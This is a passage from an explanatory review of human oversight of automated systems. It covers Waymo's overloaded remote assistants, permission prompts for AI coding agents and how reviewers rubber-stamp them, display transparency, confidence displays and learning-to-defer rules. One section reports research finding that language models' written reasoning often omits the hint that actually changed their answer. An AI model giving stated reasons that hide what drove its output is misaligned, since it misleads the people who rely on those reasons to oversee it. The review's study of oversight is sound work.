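| 17:32 | Firefighters leave for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sends robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo is blocking Grant Avenue; another fire unit cannot get past |
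| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| 17:55 | Staff call again about the ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late; Waymo suspends service at about this time |

The obstruction at the substation happened so early that a backlog of requests may not have caused it. The ambulance and Grant Avenue cases fit Waymo's account better.

The hotline was overloaded at the same time as the queue of requests from vehicles. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in vehicle requests had also delayed answers on the hotline. But the blackout doesn't fully explain the hotline's problems, because dispatchers had also made five calls on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response.

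The robotaxi safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles had trouble. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company had not stopped immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Both reasons for the delay are understandable, but if the queue grew as fast as in the example, even a short delay made it much longer.

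In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than a shortage of assistants alone would. He also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers the oldest request may not get that vehicle moving, because the one in front is still waiting for its own answer.

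In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or 43 vehicles per assistant if all of them were in use. If each answer took 30 seconds, the assistants could keep up as long as each vehicle ran for at least 21 minutes between requests. The actual times are not public, so nobody outside the company can check how close it was to that limit. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions, but none disclosed how often assistants intervene.

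Waymo has since changed its software so that it can inform the whole fleet of a regional outage. Jain said in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that vehicles at dark signals then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This lengthens NT, which was the most effective change in the example, but removes a human check that Waymo had once considered prudent. The new software also deals only with dark signals, while an earthquake could produce a surge of quite different requests. SFMTA asked regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city on request.

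### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In their manual modes, they stop to ask permission before certain actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions, or about one in 14, would have stopped for a person in manual mode. At that rate, an agent that took an action every ten seconds would stop about every 2.3 minutes.

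The number of coding agents a programmer can supervise depends on how carefully they read each prompt. Someone who spends a minute on each prompt can handle three agents, while someone who spends two seconds can handle about 70. When remote assistants for driverless vehicles are overloaded, the vehicles wait in the street, where everyone can see them. An overloaded programmer can clear the queue by clicking "approve" without reading, which makes the work appear to be going well.

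Many users also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds.

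Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, fewer approvals do not necessarily mean less oversight. This is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how many mistakes users caught or missed. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, in which more goes wrong.

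An agent can reduce the need for constant watching by stopping when it is uncertain. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The company took the high approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex.

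The approval rate alone cannot show whether a user is reviewing prompts carefully. If ten of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions, a careful user might reject all ten, plus 20 harmless actions that would waste time. A careless user who rejects 30 prompts at random will probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Both users approve 97% of the prompts, but they differ in the share of bad actions they reject, which is r in the earlier formula for accepting and overruling advice.

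Approving quickly can also be sensible. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a programmer who reads each for 30 seconds will spend more than eight hours to find each dangerous action. As in an alarm flood, they will spend most of that time reading messages that need no response. The reading is worthwhile if the action could delete a company's customer database, but not if it could only delete a file that takes a minute to recreate.

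Users do scrutinise some requests. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to judge against what the user wanted. Some of the rejections were probably requests for a better plan rather than objections to a dangerous one.

Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence of inattention. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. About 17% rejected the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

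The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. The fall during sessions may partly reflect who was still answering prompts, since people who approve quickly get through more of them. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, programmers at work would have to behave very differently from the testers for 13.6% to rise to a dependable level of protection. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims for the replacement.

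### Several agents and one reviewer

Some programmers already supervise several agents. Vaughan (2026) reports that each week, more than 10% of Codex app users manage at least three at once. In 78.9% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) in data he cites, the same developer reviewed and committed the agent's work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

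Agents are also taking on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by The Next Web, requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Longer tasks don't necessarily let one person supervise more agents, because the results may also take longer to review. An agent that works for ten minutes and needs two minutes of review has a fan-out of six, meaning one person can supervise six such agents. If it works for eight hours and produces changes that take two hours to review, the fan-out is five. A reviewer who spends only ten minutes on those changes can appear to manage 49 agents.

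Agents that share a codebase can also fail together, as the robotaxis did. They may all need help at once if a service they all use stops working. If they all start from the same wrong assumption, they might all fail to ask for help.

The attention budget includes only the times when a machine signals that it needs a person or someone notices that it does. If an agent does something harmful without signaling and nobody notices, it takes up none of its supervisor's time.

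## Interfaces that show what a system is doing and will do next

A supervisor who gets no request for help has to notice trouble on a display. Designers have proposed displays that show the machine's modes, the physics of the process it controls, or the machine's reasons, forecasts or confidence in its own advice. Researchers have tested some of these ideas much more thoroughly than others.

### The smallest display that is enough

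Comparing a machine with an operator's model of it, as Degani and Heymann did, can show that a display is inadequate, but not what should replace it. In 2007 Heymann and Degani published a procedure for deriving the replacement. The resulting display should be correct, so that an operator who relies on it can do the task, and succinct, so that it contains nothing the task doesn't require. The procedure has four steps:

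1. Sort the machine's states into the groups that the operator must be able to tell apart.
2. Go through every pair of states, and mark the pair if its two states are in different groups.
3. Check each unmarked pair again. If some event would turn it into a marked pair, mark it too. Repeat until no new marks appear.
4. Merge the states that no mark separates, and give each merged state one indication.

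The third step traces a dangerous difference in outcomes back to the states that led to it. If the same action leads to a safe result from one state and a dangerous result from another, the operator needs to know which state the machine is in before acting, even if both states are harmless now.

In the earlier autopilot example, the display showed CLIMB both when the aircraft would level off (Climb A) and when it would keep climbing (Climb B). To illustrate the procedure, we can split Climb A into the early climb and Capture, and suppose that level flight also has two internal states, "settling", in which the autopilot damps out the last small movements, and "steady", in which it has finished doing so.

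| State | What the pilot must know | Result of selecting 6,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Early climb, still below 6,000 feet | It will level off | It levels off at 6,000 |
| Capture, which began at 7,000 feet | It will level off | It changes to Climb B |
| Climb B | It will not level off | It stays in Climb B |
| Settling | It is level | It stays level |
| Steady | It is level | It stays level |

The five states make ten pairs, and the second step marks all of them except early climb with Capture and settling with steady. Selecting 6,000 feet leaves early climb unchanged but turns Capture into Climb B. The pair of early climb and Climb B is already marked, so the pair of early climb and Capture is marked too. No event separates settling from steady, so these two states merge into level flight. The display therefore needs four indications instead of two: early climb, Capture, Climb B and level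 flight.

The pilot also needs to know the altitude at which Capture began to tell which altitudes are safe to select during Capture. A line on the altitude scale could show this. Without that line, the pilot would learn of the mistake from the new label for Climb B only after making it.

The designer could also change the autopilot so that it levels off at any altitude the pilot selects. Climb B would then disappear, early climb and Capture would merge, and the original two labels would be enough. The procedure can therefore show that a machine is more complicated than its task requires, and that finding may be more useful than a better display.

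Heymann and Degani supported their procedure with worked examples, not trials with operators. The procedure determines what information a display must contain but not how to present it. It guarantees enough information only for the tasks the analyst listed, and a crew may need other information in a situation nobody foresaw.

### Showing the physics of the process

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design in the early 1990s to help operators handle situations that designers had not foreseen. The interface displays the physical limits and relations that hold while a process is working normally, so operators can see a fault that breaks one of them even if no designer anticipated it. This partly answers Norman's worry that programmers can always write a monitor for an accident that has already happened but cannot anticipate the next one.

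To build such a display, an analyst describes the process at several levels, from abstract to physical: its purpose, quantities such as mass and energy, functions such as heating, the individual pumps and valves, and their locations. The designer then looks for graphics whose shapes reflect the relations at each level.

Vicente and his colleagues tried this on a simulated process called DURESS, in which the operator supplies water to two heated tanks. For each tank, one bar shows the inflow, another shows the outflow and a column shows the volume. A line joins the ends of the two bars, and its slope shows how the volume should be changing, because:

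change in volume per second = inflow − outflow

Suppose 10 litres flow in every second and 8 flow out. The line slopes to show a rising volume, and the tank should gain 2 litres a second. If it loses 1 litre a second instead, 3 litres a second are unaccounted for. The operator can see that something is wrong, but can't yet tell whether the tank is leaking or a flow meter is faulty. On a conventional panel, the same three readings might all be within their normal ranges, so no alarm would sound.

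In 1996 Pawlak and Vicente compared two versions of the DURESS display. The first showed only the components and their settings, and the second also showed the balances. The groups using the two displays performed equally well in normal operation. When the researchers introduced faults, the group with the balances detected them faster and diagnosed them more accurately. The experiment also exposed a weakness in the second display, which showed the present state of the process but not how it had got there.

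DURESS is far simpler than a power station. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues report in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* that ecological interface design improved performance in many laboratory studies. But more than fifteen years after the approach appeared, the nuclear industry had not widely adopted it, partly because few studies had tested its practical benefits under representative conditions.

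### Actions, reasons and forecasts

A picture of the process doesn't show what the automation will do about it. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model for displays that include this information, at three levels. The first covers the machine's current goals and actions, the second the reasons for them, and the third the predicted outcome. For software that assigns drones, the first level might show that drone 3 is flying to a bridge, the second that it was chosen because it has the most fuel, and the third that it should arrive in 12 minutes but that cloud may be covering the bridge.

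Engineers call an interface transparent if it shows what the system is doing and will do next, but they also use the word for nearly the opposite. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish "seeing into" automation from "seeing through" it. A remote-control system is transparent in the second sense if it works so smoothly that the user forgets it is there. Skraaning and colleagues argue that the designers of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX deliberately chose the second kind, and cite emails between its developers and the regulator as evidence.

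The same report reviewed trials of Chen's model, mostly with military decision aids, and found mixed results. More transparency improved task performance in some trials, but performance did not always rise from one level to the next as the model predicts. Effects on trust were convincing in some cases and limited to part of the data in others. Effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers had also put different information at the same level, so the trials did not all test the same thing. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to call the model validated.

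A later study was more favourable. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that people used decision aids for controlling uninhabited vehicles more accurately when the aids were more transparent. They found no further gain in accuracy when operators could choose the level of transparency.

The most realistic tests come from the nuclear industry. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete control room. In the first two, the displays showed what individual components of the automation were doing, including controllers, protective functions and interlocks, which block an action until a condition is met. The crews appeared to perform better with these displays.

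In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays represented it as an agent. The benefit did not reappear, so Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that what helps with a valve controller will also help with an agent.

One possible reason is that an operator who wonders why a valve won't open is already looking at the valve, and can see the reason at once from an interlock symbol beside it, whereas a separate display about an agent is one more thing to watch. Another is that an automated procedure takes over more of the crew's work, and better information may not make up for that. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the type of automation and the type of display changed together. The result is a reason for caution about displays for AI agents, which resemble the display in the third experiment more than those in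 the first two.

### Showing how sure the machine is

A machine can also show how far to trust its advice at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw its continually updated confidence.

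The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This helps because stalls caused by ice on the wing and on the tail can need nearly opposite recoveries, and persisting with the wrong one makes the situation worse.

A confidence display can help a pilot decide when to follow an automated aid. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time in half of all cases and 65% of the time in the rest, while the pilot alone is right 75% of the time in both. A pilot who knows only the aid's overall accuracy does best by always following it, and will be right 80% of the time. If the display shows which cases are doubtful, the pilot can use their own judgement in those and follow the aid in the others, which raises accuracy to 85%. But if the confidence values are unrelated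 to the aid's real accuracy, the same strategy gives only 77.5%, which is worse than ignoring the display and always following the aid.

The form of the advice also matters. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with ice. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, particularly if they had the command display. A command is harder to check because it leaves out the condition it is based on, which a pilot could compare with how the aircraft is behaving.

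However, pilots may not want to weigh confidence values while making a decision. *Resilience Through Appropriation* reports interviews with professional pilots about software for choosing an airport when a flight has to divert. The pilots said they would not trust such a tool blindly, but they also rejected the idea of deliberately calibrating their trust while deciding. Their answers suggest that crews need to learn a tool's limits before the flight, although interviews are a poor guide to behaviour under pressure.

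Alarms can also show confidence. An ordinary alarm reduces a continuous reading to on or off, while a graded alarm keeps more of the reading by using several thresholds. For instance, the sensor from the earlier alarm example, which made 100,000 checks in which there were 100 faults, could have thresholds with false-alarm rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.05.

| Alarm level | Times it sounds | Real faults | Chance of a fault |
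|---|---|---|---|
| Fault likely | 70 | 60 | 86% |
| Fault possible | 111 | 21 | 19% |
| Slight sign of a fault | 4,913 | 18 | 0.4% |

A single alarm at the middle threshold would sound 181 times and catch 81 faults, the same as the top two levels of the graded alarm combined. But the graded alarm also shows the operator which 70 alarms to investigate first. The chance of a fault at each level changes with the fault rate. If one check in ten has a fault, a "slight sign" means a 29% chance of one.

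Different alarm levels can also demand different amounts of attention. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank technology by its assertiveness. The least assertive technology displays data neutrally or highlights some of it, while more assertive technology recommends, interrupts, blocks the user's work or takes control. They advise designers to be conservative, because a forceful intervention that is wrong can make the user perform much worse. On their scale, the lowest alarm level might only appear on the screen, the middle one might be highlighted, and only the top one would interrupt the user.

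### Who needs to know what, and when

Another way to decide what a machine should show is to start from the job and work out what the person and the machine need from each other at each step. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues against dividing a task into parts and assigning each part to a person or a robot, because that ignores how the parts affect each other.

They distinguish hard dependencies, which must be met for the work to go ahead, from soft ones, which are opportunities to do it better. The analyst lists the steps of the job, records who could perform each and who could help, and then decides which dependencies the design will support. The design needs suitable observability, predictability and directability for each of these.

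Meeting one need can create another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a guide dog, which helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to direct it. Similarly, an autopilot relieves a pilot of steering, but the pilot then needs to know when the autopilot is nearing the limit of its ability to control the plane. The table applies this kind of analysis to China Airlines 006, the Boeing 747 that rolled over after losing power in one engine.

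| Step | Who could do it | What the pilot needed to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the wings level | The autopilot, using the control wheel up to 22.9 degrees; the pilot could help with the rudder | How much of that range was left, and how fast it was shrinking | While there was still time to use the rudder |
| Hand over control | The pilot | How far the wheel was turned, and which way the aircraft would roll | Before disconnecting the autopilot |

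At first the pilot's rudder input was a soft dependency, because the autopilot could hold the wings level without it. As the wheel approached its limit, the autopilot began to need the rudder and the dependency became hard, but a display of the autopilot's mode would not have shown this change.

Johnson and colleagues used their method to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams from eight countries competed in three tasks, and theirs came first. This shows that the method can work in a demanding project, but one competition isn't enough to tell how much of the result was due to the method and how much to the team's skill.

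Designers with less time can use a checklist. Jalaeian and colleagues published their 14 joint-activity heuristics in December 2025, drawing on 120 articles. Some of them answer the question of who needs to know what quite directly:

- A display should show the current mode, its goals, how the automation behaves in it, and what would cause a change to another mode.
- It should let users predict what the automation will do next, and how that may change over time.
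- It should show which data only the automation has, which only the user has, and which neither has.
- Users need the ability and the time to take a larger part in the work when necessary, so the design has to account for their other tasks.

The first of these would have required the display to show the Capture altitude. A display alone can't meet the last, because a robotaxi assistant with a long queue might have perfect information about every vehicle and still have no time to use it.

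Eight practitioners tried an early version of the heuristics on five designs, and another 13 used a revised version to rate two technologies each. Jalaeian and colleagues then rewrote the heuristics in response to the feedback. This process tests whether designers can understand and apply the heuristics, but not whether operators do better with designs that score well on them. Jalaeian and colleagues call for practical tests.

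*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into six categories, including information sharing, control and safety. The researchers then classified 412 of 448 requirements from a separate collection. An engineer could use the categories to find gaps in a specification, such as having no requirements for control.

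### Does more information mean more work?

Every new item on a display takes time to read. In the trials of Chen's model, though, the measured effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to some aspects of it. That is mildly reassuring, but an average over a session can hide the few busy minutes when an operator has no time to spare.

The effect probably depends on whether a display replaces some of the operator's work or only adds to it. The sloping line in DURESS saves the operator a subtraction, while a paragraph explaining a drone's route gives the operator more to read. If the paragraph takes 20 seconds to read and the decision is due in 10, it is useless even if it is accurate.

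The approaches also differ in how much they show. Heymann and Degani remove every distinction the task doesn't need, whereas Jalaeian and colleagues want displays to organise data without reducing it. Both can be right, but for different systems. Mode labels describe a machine whose states the designer knows completely, so the designer can safely merge some of them. A plant or a patient can fail in ways nobody has listed, so the discarded detail may matter.

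*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies on autonomous ships and proposes a system that estimates the remote operator's state and adjusts what it explains, and when, to avoid overload. The system is still a proposal, and it would have to overcome a problem that Klein and colleagues raised in 2004, which is that a machine becomes harder to predict when it adapts to its user. If an explanation were missing, the operator would have to work out whether there was nothing to explain or the system had withheld it because it estimated that they were too busy.

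### Faults that the system has not sensed

A display can show only what something has measured, yet under one of the heuristics it should also show how the automation's interpretation of the world differs from reality, even when the automation can't detect this itself. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle with mud on its sensors, which might interpret a clear road as full of obstacles.

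A display can help a person detect a fault only if the fault makes one thing it shows disagree with another. If the vehicle's interpretation appears beside a picture from a clean camera, a person may notice that they differ. The position of the control wheel gave a similar clue on China Airlines 006. In DURESS, one equation links the three readings, so a false reading or a leak makes them inconsistent. Without the outflow meter, the inconsistency would not show, because a falling level could also mean that more water is flowing out.

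Confidence displays offer weaker protection. If the aid calculates its confidence from the same faulty input as its advice, it can show high confidence in wrong advice. The remedy is another source of information, such as a second sensor, a colleague on site or a recent photograph. A display can still help by showing when a conclusion rests on only one source, so that people know to look for another.

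### Reasons that may not match the computation

The CAPTURE label on an autopilot can come directly from the variable that controls the aircraft. But a language model's explanation of its advice is more text that the model generates, so it may sound sensible without describing what produced the advice.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which the hint had evidently changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures may no longer be typical, but they show that a display of a model's stated reasons can omit the one that changed its answer.

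This is a serious problem for the second level of Chen's model and for the heuristic that a display should show how and why the automation reached its current decision. It is less serious for displays that don't depend on the automation's own account of its reasoning. The icing aid in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment was a neural network, and pilots benefited from seeing its confidence. A developer can check confidence values against outcomes by testing whether advice given with 90% confidence is right 90% of the time.

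Jalaeian and colleagues also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output changes. For example, if a program recommends a drug and gives a potassium reading as the reason, a doctor could change the reading to normal and run the program again. If the recommendation stays the same, potassium was probably not decisive, although the program may be getting the same information from a related test. The check takes time, so it is more suitable for a developer before release or a doctor who isn't rushed than for a pilot on approach.

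## Dividing decisions between people and machines

An operator with a good display still needs to know which decisions to make and which to leave to the machine. Most systems use one of five arrangements, or a mixture of them.

| Arrangement | How it works | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The machine proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it | The action doesn't happen |
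| Veto | The machine announces an action and carries it out unless a person stops it | The action happens |
| Judge first | The person records a decision, then sees the machine's advice and can change their mind | There is no decision |
| Adaptive automation | Control moves between person and machine as the workload changes | It depends on who has control at the time |
| Deferral | The machine decides most cases and passes selected ones to a person | The selected cases wait |

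The choice between approval and veto matters most when nobody responds. Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and a busy supervisor leaves one in ten unanswered. About 98 of those 100 proposals are useful and two are harmful. Requiring approval stops all 100, which prevents the two harmful actions but loses the 98 useful ones, whereas a veto arrangement lets all 100 go ahead. Approval is therefore better if a harmful action is more than 49 times as bad as the loss of a useful one. The Army's automatic setting for the Patriot was a veto arrangement, which makes sense during a missile attack, when failing to fire can lead to many deaths.

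In adaptive automation, the machine takes over tasks when the operator is overloaded and hands them back when there is less to do. This could slow the loss of skill, because the operator regularly does the work by hand. But the person and the machine have to be about equally good at any task they exchange, or the quality of the work will change with every switch. The operator also has to keep track of who is doing what, which is another way mode confusion can arise.

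### The deferral rule

Deferral divides the work case by case. Let M be the machine's expected loss on a case, meaning the average harm from its errors on cases like it. Let H be the person's expected loss and c the cost of having the person review the case. The machine should pass the case on if:

H + c < M

Each case adds either M or H + c to the total loss, so choosing the smaller one every time gives the smallest total.

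Suppose the machine errs on 10% of a certain kind of case and each error loses one point. Reviewing 100 of these cases takes staff time worth 2 points. Whether the review is worth that time depends on what the reviewer can see.

| Who decides | Errors in 100 cases | Cost of review | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A person with the full file | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A person with only a summary | 15 | 2 | 17 |

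Deferring a case to a human reviewer helps if the reviewer has the full file, but does harm if a summary has removed the details that would have corrected the machine. An organisation can therefore ruin a good deferral rule without changing the machine, either by giving reviewers less to read or by making reviews more burdensome. Even a review of the full file stops being worthwhile once its burden reaches 4 points.

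Since the 1950s, researchers had studied machines that can decline to answer, but the usual method applied the same penalty to every rejected case, regardless of who handled it next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that penalty with the loss from the decision of the person who would take the case, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a program is bad at detecting a type of melanoma that lacks pigment. Under the older method, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the program errs on 20% of them and the doctor on 30%, the patients are better off with the program. The two methods agree only if the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

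Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to use examples of an expert's decisions to train a model that can either answer or defer to the expert. They treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. During training, the model gets credit for the right answer, and also for deferring on examples that the expert got right. They proved that the best possible model under this scoring defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's own best answer. This is the deferral rule for the case in which reviews are free and all errors count equally.

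This method also changes what the machine learns. Suppose half of a hospital's cases are type A and half are type B, and its doctors are right on 95% of A and 70% of B. A simple program could be right on 80% of each type, or on 60% of A and 95% of B. On its own, the first version is better, with 80% accuracy against 77.5%. But if the doctors take all the type A cases, combined accuracy is 87.5% with the first version and 95% with the second, so the hospital should prefer the program that is more accurate on the cases its doctors more often get wrong.

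Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave the deferral method estimates of how uncertain each diagnosis was. When looking for fluid around the lungs, their system referred 36% of patients to a human expert, while a version without these estimates had to refer 69% to reach the same score for accuracy. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) covers penalties that combine a weight for the expert's errors with a fixed amount for each consultation, as in the hospital example with the 2-point review.

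### Reviewers who get tired, busy or misled

Most of these methods assume that the expert's accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was about 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In the example, if tiredness raises the reviewer's error rate from 6% to 9%, the total loss from deferral becomes 11 points, and the machine should keep the case.

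Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether an expert's recent answers were right and adjusts which cases it passes on. It was more accurate than ordinary deferral on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, but the experts in all three tests were simulated. A hospital may not learn for months whether a radiologist was right, which is too late to detect a brief drop in accuracy.

The group of experts can also change, and experts can be busy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a group that changes over time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies experts with a queue of work, where the system has to learn how accurate they are from delayed feedback on only the cases they reviewed. A queue raises c because each new case has to wait behind the others, as Waymo's vehicles did during the San Francisco blackout. A rule that treats c as fixed will keep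 sending cases to people who cannot get to them.

The mix of cases a machine passes to people can make them less accurate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which one class made up only about 3% of the training data. With the machine deciding about 90% of all cases, the methods still passed on 38% to 48% of the rare class. The researchers then asked 226 people to each classify 150 galaxy images that a deferral method had passed on. People who received a very lopsided set did worse on the class that dominated it, whichever class that was.

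Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers, like a student who has ticked "B" six times in a row. Their analysis of the cause was exploratory, and the participants needed no expertise in astronomy, so specialists may react differently. But the result challenges an assumption behind the rule, because a reviewer's error rate on an ordinary mix of cases may be a poor estimate of H for the cases the machine sends.

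### Cases the machine does not recognise as unfamiliar

The rule compares true expected losses, but a working system has only estimates based on cases like those in its training data. Suppose a program trained to classify chest X-rays as healthy, pneumonia or collapsed lung receives one from a patient with a fourth condition. Any answer it gives will be wrong, but its probabilities for the three options must add up to 100%, and it might give pneumonia 97%. Its estimated loss is then 3 points per 100 cases, against 8 for a review, so it does not send the case for review.

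*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists several flawed assumptions about oversight, including that systems will hand over unusual cases to people. A system won't request help with an obstacle it hasn't detected. The report describes a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky.

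*Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* argues that a method for flagging every case outside a model's scope would solve much of the safety problem. Existing methods compare a new case with the training data, or check whether several models give the same answer. Both help, but the second has the same weakness as the traffic light shown to doctors, because all the models can make the same mistake. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies models that pass cases to a second model. It found conditions in which confidence is a poor guide to which cases to pass on, and left unfamiliar cases to future research.

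A hospital can use safeguards that don't depend on the machine's confidence. It can send every patient of a kind missing from the training data, such as young children, straight to a doctor. It can also have doctors check a random sample of the cases the machine kept. If 2% of those cases involve a condition missing from the training data, a sample of 300 will contain about six.

### Making people think first

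Deferral determines which cases reach a person, but the person may still accept whatever advice comes with them. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people stop and think while deciding, such as a checklist or a required pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

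Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first, which they could then change.

| Choice of ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
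| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with forcing functions got fewer answers right when the AI was right, about 67% against 72%. In the earlier accuracy formula, r went up and a went down. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not specifically support the judge-first arrangement.

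Participants rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An employer who chooses software by asking staff what they like could therefore choose the version that misleads them most. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions significantly improved the complete answers (ingredient and replacement) of people who enjoy demanding mental work, but made no significant difference to other participants' complete answers.

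Newer research has not settled how well these steps work with language models. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase people's mental load and worsen their performance. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing functions may even have increased automation bias in some studies. It also cites work on language-model errors in which users read the material first, highlighted parts of it or formed their own view. Having people judge first seems most worthwhile for rare, serious decisions that are not urgent. A programmer who had to write down a view before each of hundreds of permission prompts would soon do so without thinking.

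### A division of work tested on 100,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a way to divide mammography screening between software and radiologists. Normally two radiologists read every examination. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. Examinations with a low or intermediate score went to one radiologist and those with a high score went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist.

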